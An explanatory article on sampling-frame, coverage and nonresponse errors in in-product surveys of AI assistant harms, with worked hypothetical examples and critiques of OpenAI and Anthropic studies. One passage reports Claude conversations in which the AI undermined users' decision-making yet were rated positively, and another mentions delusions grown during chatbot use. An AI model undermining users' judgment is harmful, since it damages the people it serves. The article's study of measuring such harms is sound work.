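# Sampling frame and nonresponse errors in in-product surveys of AI assistant harms

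## In-product harm surveys and the errors that affect them

In an in-product harm survey, a company asks its users, inside the product, whether the product has harmed them. AI companies use these surveys to ask about emotional dependence on a chatbot, loneliness, loss of skill and bad advice, and they usually publish the result as a percentage. Survey researchers call that percentage a prevalence if it represents the share of a defined group who experienced the harm in a stated period, such as a month.

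Even without surveys, AI companies have usage records, which show the sessions, devices and age of each account. They can also run a conversation classifier, a model that automatically labels conversations, for example for signs of emotional dependence. Neither source shows what happens after a session ends. Someone who acts on wrong advice about a lease and finds out a month later may never mention it to the chatbot. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) gave this limit as its reason for building an interviewing tool. Its earlier analysis covered only what happened within conversations with its assistant, Claude, and not what people did with the output or how they felt about it. Companies can also lack basic facts about their users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) noted that OpenAI's platform did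 not collect users' gender or their earlier experience with AI.

People's accounts of how they use AI can also differ from usage records. When Anthropic interviewed professionals about their work, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, in which the AI works alongside the person, but only 47% of tasks fell under that label in the company's analysis of actual Claude conversations. Anthropic listed several possible reasons: the two groups of people may differ, users may rework the output after the chat ends, and people may see their own use as more collaborative than it is. The first figure is also a share of people, while the second is a share of tasks. We can't tell from the two figures alone which explanation is right, and the same problem arises whenever a harm survey disagrees with the records.

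### Where the method came from

In-product surveys are older than chatbots. Google began developing its Happiness Tracking Surveys in 2006 to track users' satisfaction with its products, and Müller and Sedley's *HaTS* (2014) describes the procedure. Google randomly divides a product's users into groups, one for each week of the year, and invites that week's group through a link or a banner. It samples users rather than page views, so that someone who visits once in the week has a similar chance of being invited to someone who visits daily. It does not invite the same user again for 12 weeks, which limits each week's invitations to about 8% of all users. It avoids pop-ups that block the page until the user responds, because they interrupt people's work and often annoy them. The invitation has neutral wording ("Help us improve" the product) so that it doesn't attract mainly people who want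 to vent or praise. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley* reports that Google later added smiley faces to the satisfaction scale so that more people would notice and answer the survey.

All this improved on the feedback form that sits permanently in a menu, which mostly collects the views of people who have a problem at that moment. Müller and Sedley acknowledged that problems remained. Many users may never notice the link. Frequent visitors see the invitation more often than occasional ones, so heavy users are probably over-represented despite the random draw. Nobody had formally evaluated the questionnaire's validity.

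They argued that such distortions matter less in a comparison. If the same kinds of people answer before and after a redesign, the distortion affects both figures and largely cancels out of the difference. That is a fair argument for a team that wants to know whether satisfaction rose or fell. But a company that uses Google's method to count harms usually needs to know how many users were affected, and a single estimate keeps the full distortion.

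### Three instruments

AI companies now use three instruments. The first is a short pop-up survey with a few closed questions, shown to people while they use the product. OpenAI ran one with 11 multiple-choice questions on the ChatGPT website. The second is an interview in which a language model works through planned questions and chooses follow-ups based on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used such interviews with 80,508 Claude users. The third is a paid study or trial, in which volunteers agree to do more work for money. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab offered participants $100 to complete a 28-day trial in which researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of ChatGPT and different daily tasks.

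Companies keep adding to this stock. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, covers about 2,000 Claude users.

A survey's instrument and its method of recruiting participants are separate choices, though reports often conflate them. Anthropic first tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay. This was an opt-in study, meaning that participants volunteered and had no known chance of being selected from the population the study described. Anthropic could use the same interview with a random sample of accounts.

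A one-minute pop-up is too short to find out what a user meant by "dependent". A 10- to 15-minute AI interview leaves room for that, but it takes more of the user's time and requires the user to tell an AI about trouble with an AI. This may produce a mode effect, a change in the answers caused by how, where or by whom the question is asked. Studies that run for weeks also lose participants between the start and the later waves of questions, which is called attrition.

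### An example with a known answer

Nobody knows the true prevalence of a harm in a real product, so it is hard to tell how far off a survey's estimate is. A hypothetical assistant with fixed numbers avoids this problem. It has 1,000,000 monthly users of two kinds.

| | Light users | Heavy users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions per user in a month | 4 | 60 | 9.6 on average |
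| Total sessions in a month | 3,600,000 | 6,000,000 | 9,600,000 |
| Share harmed in a month | 1% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Number harmed in a month | 9,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

A survey of this assistant's users with no errors would find that 1.5% had been harmed. Heavy users are six times as likely to be harmed as light users and account for well over half of all sessions, but 9,000 of the 15,000 harmed people are light users because there are so many more of them. A company that studied only its heaviest users would find the highest rate of harm but miss most of the people harmed.

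### One user, from population to published figure

Survey researchers use the total survey error framework to classify the reasons an estimate misses the true value. Lohr's *Coverage and Sampling* defines total survey error as the difference between a survey's estimate and the unknown value in the population. "Error" here does not imply that anyone made a mistake. The standard textbook, *Survey Methodology* by Groves, Fowler and colleagues (2009), divides this difference into gaps that arise between one step of a survey and the next. These gaps are easiest to see by following one person through the survey.

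Suppose a heavy user of the example assistant talks to it most nights and has stopped seeing two friends as a result. She is one of the 15,000, and the company wants its figure to include people like her.

The first step is to choose the target population, the people the published figure should describe. Here that is everyone who used the assistant during the month. By contrast, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about chatbots and health, and its results describe all US adults, including those who have never opened a chatbot. A company can't describe that population by surveying only its own users, and Pew's figure can't be used as the rate among one product's users.

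Next the company needs a sampling frame, the list or rule that decides who can be invited. The rule might be "all personal accounts older than two weeks". If the woman deleted her old account to try to quit, then opened a new one ten days ago, she has no chance of an invitation. If she keeps two older accounts, she has two chances. Both cases cause coverage error, which occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population or counts some people more than once. Leaving people out doesn't bias the estimated rate of harm if they have the harm at the same rate as the people in the frame. The United Nations handbook *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* makes the same point about households, explaining that the estimate is biased when the part left out differs from the part observed. People who delete and reopen accounts may well differ, if some of them are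 trying to quit.

The company draws a sample from the frame. If it picks 20,000 accounts at random from a million, each account has a 2% chance of selection. A second draw would pick different people and give a slightly different survey result. This variation is called sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Inviting everyone in the frame eliminates sampling error but not the other errors.

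Suppose a user is selected for the survey. The banner appears at one in the morning, in the middle of a conversation, and she closes it. Every invited person has some probability of answering, called the response propensity, and hers may be low that night for reasons related to the harm the company wants to measure. Nonresponse error arises when invited people who answer differ on the harm from those who do not. A low response rate alone does not cause it. If harmed and unharmed users ignored the banner equally often, the harm rate among respondents would still be about 1.5%.

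A survey might ask, "In the past month, has using the assistant reduced the time you spend with friends?" A user whose true answer is "yes" may click "no" because she is ashamed, blames her friends, or wants the box to go away. The difference between her answer and the truth is measurement error. Groves and colleagues separate this from an earlier gap, between the concept researchers want to measure and the question they write. For example, a user may see her friends less because she has moved to another city, and use the assistant to fill the time. If she truthfully answered "yes", researchers would count her as dependent on the assistant, though she might not be.

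Analysts can introduce two smaller errors before publication. They can misclassify free-text answers, and any weights they apply to make respondents resemble the user base can add error. When the company publishes a figure such as "1.2% of users, plus or minus 0.5 points", the margin typically covers only sampling error, as Salganik points out in his textbook *Bit by Bit*.

Groves and Lyberg observed in *Total Survey Error* (2010) that estimating the separate components of error puts heavy demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys do not attempt it. They saw the framework's lasting value at the design stage, as a way to balance the various errors against their costs. Readers of finished results can also use it to ask what the company did at each step.

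The errors can offset one another. In the example, heavy users see the banner more often, which raises the figure, while shame lowers it, so the published 1.5% could be correct by chance. The company would have no way of knowing, and the errors might not cancel out the next time it ran the survey.

### Bias, variance and opt-in samples

Some of these errors vary randomly from one survey to the next, while others always shift the estimate in the same direction. *Bit by Bit* illustrates the distinction with 1,000 hypothetical repetitions of the same survey. The bias is the average of the 1,000 estimates minus the true value, and the variance is the spread of the estimates around that average. The expected squared error of a single survey is the squared bias plus the variance, so either one can make a survey inaccurate.

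A large survey with a small bias can be more accurate than a small unbiased one. One survey of the example assistant collects 400 answers without bias. Its estimates centre on the true rate of 1.5%, with a standard deviation, and therefore a typical error, of about 0.6 percentage points. A second survey collects 10,000 answers, but harmed users are slightly more likely to reply, so its estimates centre on 1.8%. Their standard deviation is only 0.13 points, and their typical error, including the bias, is about 0.33 points.

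The second survey is also more misleading if readers take its margin of error at face value. The first survey would typically report 1.5% plus or minus 1.2 points, a range that contains the true value but is so wide that it is nearly useless. The second would typically report 1.8% plus or minus 0.26 points, and that range, 1.54% to 2.06%, excludes the true value. If the second survey were repeated many times, its range would miss the true value more than half the time.

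The same distinction explains the usual preference for probability samples. In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which lets statisticians prove how close estimates will tend to be to the true value. In an opt-in sample, those chances are unknown. But the proofs also require everyone selected to answer. Salganik's *Bit by Bit* notes that nonresponse in commercial telephone surveys sometimes reaches 90%, and that at such levels nobody knows the real chance that a given person ends up in the data. It concludes that the two kinds of sample differ less in practice than many researchers believe.

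When a company shows a survey banner to randomly chosen accounts and only a few percent respond, the respondents are not a probability sample of its users in the sense that proofs about probability sampling require. Random invitation still seems worth the trouble mainly because the company has a list of everyone it invited, along with their usage records, and can check whether nonrespondents used the product differently. No such list of nonrespondents exists for volunteers from a crowdwork site.

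### Why harms are harder to count than satisfaction

Every respondent to a satisfaction survey adds information, because everyone who uses a product has some level of satisfaction with it, but most people have no serious harm to report. Google often aims for 400 or 1,000 answers in a survey round. At the example assistant's true rate, 400 answers would include about six harmed people and 1,000 answers about fifteen. Two or three more or fewer reports of harm, whether by chance or because somebody misread the question, would visibly change the result.

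The emotional use of chatbots that worries many researchers seems to be rare. An Anthropic study classed 2.9% of interactions with Claude as affective, meaning that they involved emotional or personal needs, and found that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. These shares of conversations cannot be converted into shares of people, since one user may account for hundreds of conversations, and most of those conversations presumably harm nobody.

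Emotional use of ChatGPT is also concentrated in a small group of users. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers for emotional cues over the conversations of roughly 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most of these users rarely triggered most of the classifiers, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) concluded that effects on so small a group may not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform. For example, the average loneliness score could stay flat while a few thousand people became much lonelier.

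Embarrassment may also discourage users from reporting harms. Phang and colleagues expected that users might be uncomfortable sharing highly personal interactions, or might find it hard to report on them objectively. Even using AI at work carries a social stigma, which 69% of the 1,000 people from general occupations interviewed by Anthropic mentioned. Users probably find it harder to tell a company that its chatbot has replaced their friends than that they use it for email, though some may find it easier to tell a machine than a colleague. Other users may not recognize a harm. In an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, as The Decoder reported in *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, users whose decision-making the AI had undermined initially rated those conversations positively, so a satisfaction survey taken at that point would have counted the conversations as successes.

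Finally, the harm itself can change who responds. Users who lost money because of bad advice may have cancelled their accounts and so never see the survey, and users in a low mood may dismiss every prompt. Both cases lead the survey to underestimate harm. Users angry about bad advice may welcome the chance to complain, which leads it to overestimate harm. Users deeply attached to the assistant may respond out of something like loyalty and report no problems, so harmed people are counted as unharmed. The net effect depends on the harm, the product and the wording of the invitation, and the responses contain no record of the people who didn't answer.

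## Choosing the population and drawing the sample

Before a company can report that 1.5% of its users were harmed last month, it has to define harm and choose the period, the population and the unit, which may be a person, an account, a session or a conversation. Each of these decisions changes the percentage, even if the product stays the same.

### What the percentage counts

In the example assistant, 15,000 of 1,000,000 monthly users, or 1.5%, have experienced the harm. Suppose harmed users open the assistant as often as other light or heavy users do, which is four sessions a month for light users and 60 for heavy users. Harmed users then account for 396,000 of the 9,600,000 sessions, or 4.1%. Suppose also that each person's harm came from a single session, such as one in which the assistant misread a lease. Harm then occurred in 15,000 sessions, or 0.16% of the total. All three percentages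 are correct, and the largest is about 26 times the smallest.

Real products show similar gaps. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates, from an analysis of conversations rather than a survey, that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, though only the message figure includes implicit signs. The share of users is presumably higher because one worrying message is enough to count a user, while most of that user's other messages are unremarkable.

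A team that wants to know how often its model receives a dangerous request needs the share of messages that contain one. For a harm survey, the person is usually the right unit, because harms such as losing friends or money happen to people. Much published research on chatbot use samples conversations, so it cannot be used to estimate a share of people. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, randomly sampled about 144,000 conversations a day from Microsoft's Copilot, 37.5 million in all. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, also used a representative sample of conversations. In the example, 62.5% of a random sample of sessions would come from heavy users.

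The period the survey covers matters just as much. If the same 15,000 people experience the harm every month, the yearly figure is also 1.5%. If each user's risk is instead independent from month to month, at 1% for light users and 6% for heavy ones, about 15% of users experience the harm at least once in a year. A monthly figure alone does not show which case is closer to the truth, so multiplying it by twelve does not give a reliable yearly figure. The survey has to ask about the period that the company wants to report.

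The definition of the harm also needs a threshold. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so someone who is fond of a chatbot but sees friends as often as before does not count. A looser definition would produce a higher figure from the same users.

### The size of a coverage error

Once the company has settled on a quantity, it needs a frame that includes the people in question. *Survey Methodology* gives a formula for the damage when some of them are missing, which *Errors of nonobservation*, a textbook chapter on research with smartphones and fitness trackers, sets out:

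coverage bias = share of the population missed × (rate among those covered − rate among those missed)

Suppose that 40% of the example assistant's users open it only on their phones, that 2% of these mobile users have the harm, and that the company surveys only people on its website. The 400,000 mobile users include 8,000 of the 15,000 harmed people. The other 7,000 are among the 600,000 web users, a rate of about 1.17%. The formula gives an error of 0.4 × (1.17 − 2), or about −0.33 percentage points, so a survey with no other errors would report about 1.2% instead of 1.5%. If the company applied the 1.17% rate to all its users, it would estimate about 11,700 harmed people and miss about 3,300.

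A much smaller gap in the frame can bias the estimate more. Suppose instead that the frame covers phones and the web but leaves out the 20,000 people who closed their accounts during the month, and that 30% of those people had the harm. The frame covers 98% of users but misses 6,000 of the 15,000 harmed people, and the rate among the remaining users is 0.9%.

Using the formula requires the rate among the missing people, which the survey did not measure. Researchers usually use proxies instead, as *Errors of nonobservation* explains. They report how large the missing group is, or they check whether it differs from the covered group in characteristics related to the outcome. An AI company can do this better than most survey organisations, because its usage records show how often and at what hours mobile-only users open the product. But the records do not show how many of those users experience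 the harm, so for most groups the company can only reason about the likely direction of the error.

### Who is missing, and which way the error runs

Surveys can easily miss mobile-only users, who may be a growing group. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. Epoch AI says one possible reason is a shift from the website to the app. If so, a pop-up that appears only on the website reaches a shrinking share of users.

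People also use assistants differently on their phones. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that health was the leading topic on mobile at every hour of the day, while work topics were prominent on desktop but not among the most frequent uses on phones. In *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah analyzed over half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. Conversations about emotional well-being were 75% more common on mobile than on desktop, and questions about symptoms and managing conditions were twice as common. These shares of conversations do not show that anyone came to harm, but they suggest that a web-only survey will understate emotional dependence and harm from health advice, and may overstate loss of skill at work. Anthropic's monthly Economic Index Survey samples personal accounts at least two weeks old, and reduces this problem by emailing people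 who use Claude only on mobile (Anthropic, 2026).

The hours when a survey runs can create a similar gap. Tolmachev and colleagues found that emotions and well-being made up 3.4% of Copilot's health queries in the morning and daytime and 5.2% at night. A survey banner shown only during office hours will reach fewer of the people who open the assistant because they cannot sleep.

A sample drawn from user accounts misses people who use a chatbot without logging in. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use excluded them, along with under-18s and business and education accounts. Logged-out users are probably mostly occasional users, who are unlikely to be dependent, so leaving them out probably raises the estimated rate of dependence. It is less clear whether leaving them out raises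 or lowers the estimated rate of harm from bad advice, because one wrong answer about a medicine can hurt someone on their first visit.

Excluding business accounts can bias estimates of different harms in opposite directions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded all enterprise traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers use up to September 2026, excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding product. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. If people lose skills mainly by delegating work tasks to an assistant, a survey of personal accounts will understate skill loss among all users. Such a survey will probably overstate emotional dependence, because few people seek companionship from software their employer provides.

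People who use a company's model through other firms' products, built on its API, are harder to survey. Someone who talks every night to a companion app of this kind is the app maker's customer, and the company that trained the model may have no way to invite them. If companion apps attract lonely people, a survey of the company's own product will understate the harm associated with its model. The result can still be correct if the company describes it as covering only its own product.

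These surveys usually exclude minors. According to OpenAI's summary of its 2024 survey and its 28-day trial with MIT, both studies excluded users who reported being under 18. The exclusion is understandable, because asking children about distress raises problems of consent, but it means the results describe only adults. It also relies on self-reported age, so a 15-year-old who entered a false birth year stays in the frame and counts as an adult. If teenagers are more easily harmed than adults, excluding them makes the figure for all users too low, by an amount that can't be estimated from a survey of adults.

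Limiting a survey to certain languages has a less predictable effect. OpenAI said its research on emotional use covered only English conversations and participants in the United States, and called for studies in other languages and cultures. If an assistant gives worse advice in languages with less training data, an English-only survey will understate the harm from bad advice. Emotional dependence might be more or less common elsewhere, with no strong reason to expect either.

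Leaving out people who quit because of the harm almost always lowers the estimated rate of harm. Data breaches also make people cautious, and *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) shows how a survey can miss the people affected. The researchers emailed victims of a breach involving a crypto wallet, but spam filters stopped some invitations, and the researchers could not reach victims who had used one-time email addresses as a security precaution. An AI company can reach some of the users who have closed their accounts by sampling from accounts that were active at the start of the month and emailing those who have since left, if its privacy rules let it keep their addresses for that purpose.

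Some harmed people are too unwell to answer a survey. A person in hospital with delusions that grew during long chatbot conversations will not see a banner, and might not recognise the harm if they did. Relatives can sometimes report it instead. The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) come from a project with a separate form for second-hand accounts. The form records the affected person's age, the chatbot they used, whether the respondent is their parent, sibling or partner, and whether the affected person said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. Reports like these can reveal kinds of harm that a pop-up would miss, but they cannot provide a prevalence because nobody knows how many users the 185 cases came from or how many similar cases went unreported.

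Lawsuits have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* mentions that a court has coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. The people in such cases may never appear in a survey of current users, and the number of cases depends on who finds a lawyer as well as on how many people were harmed.

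Finally, an assistant can harm people who have never used it. Tolmachev and colleagues found that one in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms and managing conditions was on behalf of someone else, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner. If a parent with an account follows wrong advice about a child's dose, the child is the one harmed. Strictly, omitting the child isn't a coverage error when the target population is users, because the child isn't a user. But a reader who takes "1.5% of users" as a measure of all the harm will underestimate the total. To include these people, a company has to change the target population. It might survey the general public, or ask users whether anyone else was harmed by the assistant's advice. The second approach can count the same child twice if both parents answer.

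### Accounts are not people

A frame can contain people with several accounts and also accounts shared by several people. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* includes the second mismatch in its definition too.

Duplicate accounts distort the estimate when harmed people hold more accounts than others. Suppose every heavy user of the example assistant has two accounts, perhaps to get around a usage limit, and every light user has one. The frame then lists 1,100,000 accounts, of which 21,000 belong to harmed people. A random sample of accounts would give an estimate of 1.9% instead of 1.5%, even if everyone answered truthfully. The company can correct this by asking how many accounts each respondent used during the month and giving someone with two accounts half the weight of someone with one.

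Shared accounts need the opposite correction. If a couple shares a subscription, one invitation represents two people, and whoever is using the account when the banner appears will answer it, which is probably the heavier user. Ideally the survey would ask how many people use the account, pick one of them at random, and weight that person's answer by that number. Random selection is hard in a one-minute pop-up, so a simpler precaution is to ask whether the account is shared and check whether excluding shared accounts changes the result.

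Some accounts do not represent an individual person. *TED-On* (2019), an error framework for research on data from online platforms, notes that bots and businesses act as users and so enter the sampling frame. On an AI assistant, an account that runs an automated script may open thousands of sessions without a person present. Such accounts rarely complete surveys, but they inflate the estimated number of users harmed if the company multiplies its estimated harm rate by the number of active accounts.

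### Sampling by session

Even a perfect frame can produce a badly skewed sample if the survey selects sessions instead of people. It is a tempting design because it is simple to program: every time someone opens the product, the software shows the survey with a fixed probability p. The chance that a user misses it in one session is 1 − p, and the chance of missing it in all of s independent sessions is (1 − p)^s. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

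1 − (1 − p)^s

With p at 1%, a light user of the example assistant, who has four sessions a month, has a 3.9% chance of seeing the survey. A heavy user, who has 60 sessions, has a 45.3% chance. The survey reaches about 35,500 light users and 45,300 heavy users, so heavy users make up more than half of the sample but only a tenth of the population. Of the 80,700 people reached, about 3,070 have experienced the harm. If everyone reached answered once and truthfully, the company would report a rate of 3.8%, two and a half times the true rate.

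| Chance of the prompt per session | Light users reached | Heavy users reached | Harm rate among people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 45.3% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 100% | 1.5% |

Showing the prompt less often makes the bias worse. At very low probabilities, the result approaches 4.1%, the share of sessions that belong to harmed people. The company meant to estimate the share of people harmed. Showing the prompt in half of all sessions would nearly remove the bias but would interrupt almost everyone.

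Sampling by session inflates the figure here because heavy users experience more of the harm. It would lower the figure for a harm that mostly affects beginners, such as trusting a made-up legal citation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If sessions rise along with messages, a session-based prompt will over-represent established users and under-represent newer ones.

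Analysts can correct the sample afterwards by weighting each respondent by the inverse of their chance of being reached. In the example, each light user counts 1/0.039, or about 25 times, and each heavy user counts 1/0.453, or about 2.2 times. The weighted sample again represents 900,000 light users and 100,000 heavy ones, and the estimate returns to 1.5%. Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because much of it now depends on a few light users. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for a simple random sample of the same size.

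Inverse weighting requires an accurate count of each user's sessions, so the company has to link each answer to the account's usage records, which an anonymous survey does not allow. It should count only sessions in which the prompt could have appeared. If the survey ran only on the website, the correct value of s for a user with two web sessions and 58 phone sessions is 2. If the company waits some weeks before inviting the same person again, sessions during that period don't count either. In a website-only survey, users with no web sessions are missing from the sampling frame, and weighting cannot correct for this because they had no chance of selection.

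A better solution is to draw accounts first, much as Müller and Sedley described at Google, and show the survey to the chosen accounts when they next open the product. If the example company draws 20,000 accounts, it can expect about 18,000 light users and 2,000 heavy ones. About 300 of the 20,000, or 1.5%, will have experienced the harm, and the company doesn't need session weights.

Drawing accounts first works only if the survey stays open long enough for the chosen people to return. In any one week, nearly all heavy users of the example assistant will open it, but only about 60% of light users will if their sessions fall at random through the month. A survey that draws accounts correctly but closes after seven days would produce an estimate of about 1.8%. This estimate describes people who used the assistant that week, who may be a reasonable target population but aren't the one the company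 set out to describe. Keeping the survey open for a full month, or emailing people who have not come back, removes most of this error.

### OpenAI's pop-up survey

The best-documented in-product survey on emotional reliance has a sensible sampling design but a serious coverage problem. Phang and colleagues ran it in mid-November 2024 and focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, because they expected real-time speech to encourage emotional use more than text does. They invited two groups and received answers from 2,333 people in a control group and 1,743 "power users", 4,076 in all.

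The researchers drew the control group at random from people who used the voice feature. Because they drew users first, they avoided the session problem at that step. For the power-user group, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages each day and added them to the group. Anyone added stayed in for the rest of the study, however little they used the feature afterwards. Over three months, the group could include as few as 1,000 people, if the same users led every day, or as many as 90,000, if the list changed completely each day. The group therefore mixes people who talk to ChatGPT for hours every night with people who used the voice feature heavily on a single day. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that the rule might bias some of the behaviour they observed, since they began to follow power users only after those users had reached a high level of use.

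Recruiting so many heavy users makes it possible to study what harmed people have in common, because the sample includes more of them. At the example assistant's rates, a random sample of 2,333 users would include about 35 people with the harm, while 1,743 heavy users would include about 105. The analyst must keep the two groups separate or weight each by its true share of users. If the example company pooled its light and heavy users in the same proportions as OpenAI's control and power groups, it would estimate the harm rate at 3.1% instead of 1.5%. Phang and colleagues avoided this mistake by reporting the groups' average answers separately, but a reader who treats the 4,076 responses as one sample of ChatGPT users will make it.

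The control group does not represent all ChatGPT users either, because everyone in it had used the voice feature. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 other conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional cues triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Surveying only voice users therefore probably gives higher figures for emotional reliance than surveying ChatGPT users in general would.

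The survey's delivery method may have had the opposite effect. The invitation was a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only in the mobile app, so voice users could respond only if they also visited the website while the survey was running. Someone who talked to ChatGPT every night on a phone but never visited the website could not take part, although the study was largely concerned with that kind of use. Phang and colleagues noted in a footnote that this limited which users saw the survey, but they did not estimate how many voice users it excluded, so the coverage formula cannot be applied.

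The questions also determine what the survey can estimate. For ten of the eleven, respondents rated how far they agreed with a statement, such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" or one about being upset to lose access for a time. The last asked whether using ChatGPT had decreased or increased their desire to interact with other people. None asked whether a specific harm had happened in a stated period. The main results are average scores on a scale from −2 to 2, which are useful for comparing heavy users with others but do not estimate the prevalence of harm. Phang and colleagues did not present them as prevalence estimates, and OpenAI's summary advises against generalising the results.

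Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary gives the number of people invited. The 4,076 responses could have come from 5,000 invitations, a response rate of 82%, or from 500,000, a rate of 0.8%. Readers can't work out the number of invitations from the size of the power-user group either. About 6,000 power users remained after the researchers kept only those who wrote or spoke mostly in English, so the full group was larger, and it was still growing when the survey ran in November. If the number of invitations sent to each of the two groups had been published, readers could have calculated how many people declined.

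## Who answers the prompt and why a very large sample does not help

Even a company that publishes its number of invitations can choose among several response rates, some of which leave out harmed users who never saw the prompt.

### From invitation to usable answer

An answer counts only if the software shows the user the prompt, the user notices it, opens it, starts the questions and finishes them, and the analysts keep the answers after removing duplicates and careless responses. Suppose the company behind the example assistant draws 20,000 accounts and loses people along the way like this:

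| Stage | People left | Share of accounts drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn | 20,000 | 100% |
| Shown the prompt | 16,000 | 80% |
| Noticed it | 8,000 | 40% |
| Opened it | 1,600 | 8% |
| Started | 1,000 | 5% |
| Finished | 640 | 3.2% |
| Kept after cleaning | 600 | 3% |

In a real survey, the company's logs would supply every row except "noticed", because software can record that it displayed a banner but not whether anyone read it.

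The company could report this survey's completion rate as 64% (640 of the 1,000 people who started it), 40% (of the 1,600 who opened it), or 4% (of the 16,000 who were shown it). If the banner was shown to most people two or three times, for a total of 40,000 displays, a dashboard that divides by displays would show 1.6%.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US survey researchers, publishes *Standard Definitions* so that response rates from different surveys mean the same thing. Its strictest version, Response Rate 1, is

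complete answers ÷ (complete + partial + refused + not reached + other nonrespondents + unknown eligibility)

"Unknown eligibility" covers cases that may not belong to the target population. The example survey's rate is 600 ÷ 20,000, or 3%. Response Rate 2 adds partial answers to the numerator. If 160 of the people who broke off had already answered the question about harm, and the company uses their answers, that rate is 3.8%. Response Rate 3 includes only the estimated eligible share of the unknown cases in the denominator. If 2,000 of the accounts might be automated scripts and the company estimates that half of them are, the denominator falls to 19,000 and the rate rises from 3% to 3.2%. AAPOR calls a fraction that leaves out people the survey never reached a "cooperation rate", and most product dashboard figures are closer to that.

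In a harm survey, people who never see the prompt can matter more than people who refuse to answer it. About 300 of the 20,000 people drawn have experienced the harm. Suppose 100 of them stop using the assistant before the prompt can appear. Even if all 16,000 people who saw the prompt answered truthfully, the company would find only 200 harmed people and report 1.25% instead of 1.5%. The cooperation rate would be 100%, but Response Rate 1 would be 80%, so readers could at least see that a fifth of the sample is missing.

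### How nonresponse becomes bias

The bias from nonresponse has the same form as the bias from gaps in the frame:

nonresponse bias = share who do not answer × (rate among respondents − rate among nonrespondents)

Suppose 3% of unharmed people answer and 6% of harmed people do. In the sample, 591 of the 19,700 unharmed people and 18 of the 300 harmed people answer, so the company reports a harm rate of 18 out of 609, or 3.0%, about twice the true rate of 1.5%. Among the 19,391 people who did not answer, the rate is 1.45%. The formula gives a bias of 0.97 × (2.96 − 1.45), or about 1.46 percentage points. Because so few people answered, the bias is almost as large as the difference in harm rates between those who answered and those who did not.

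A formula associated with the Dutch statistician Jelke Bethlehem starts instead from each person's response propensity:

nonresponse bias ≈ covariance of response propensity and harm ÷ mean response propensity

The covariance measures how much propensity and harm rise together. It equals the average of propensity times harm (1 if the person was harmed, 0 if not), minus the product of the mean propensity and the share of people harmed. In the example, that is 0.0009 − 0.000457, or 0.000443. Dividing by the mean propensity, 0.03045, again gives 1.46 points.

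Suppose a redesigned banner doubles everyone's chance of answering, to 6% for unharmed people and 12% for harmed people. The covariance and the mean in the covariance formula both double, so the bias stays the same. The company gets twice as many answers but still reports 3.0%. Raising the response rate reduces the bias only if it brings the two groups' chances of answering closer together.

A simpler rule follows for any harm that people either have or don't have. Write H for the number of harmed people and U for the number of unharmed people, and let the unharmed answer at a rate r and the harmed at k times that rate. The respondents then include krH harmed people and rU unharmed people, so the odds of harm among them are

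krH ÷ rU = k × (H ÷ U)

The r cancels out, so the observed odds are k times the true odds. In the example, the true odds are 15,000 to 985,000, or 0.0152. Multiplying by k and converting the result to a percentage gives the figure the company would publish.

| How many times as likely harmed people are to answer (k) | Published harm rate, when the truth is 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 0.76% |
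| 1 | 1.5% |
| 1.4 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 5.7% |

Run backwards, with a range of guesses for k, the same rule gives a range for the true rate.

The ratios at each stage multiply. If harmed people are half as likely to see the prompt because many have quit, 1.5 times as likely to open it once they see it, and 0.8 times as likely to finish, then k is 0.6 and the company reports 0.9%. A company that measured only who opens the prompt would conclude its figure was too high.

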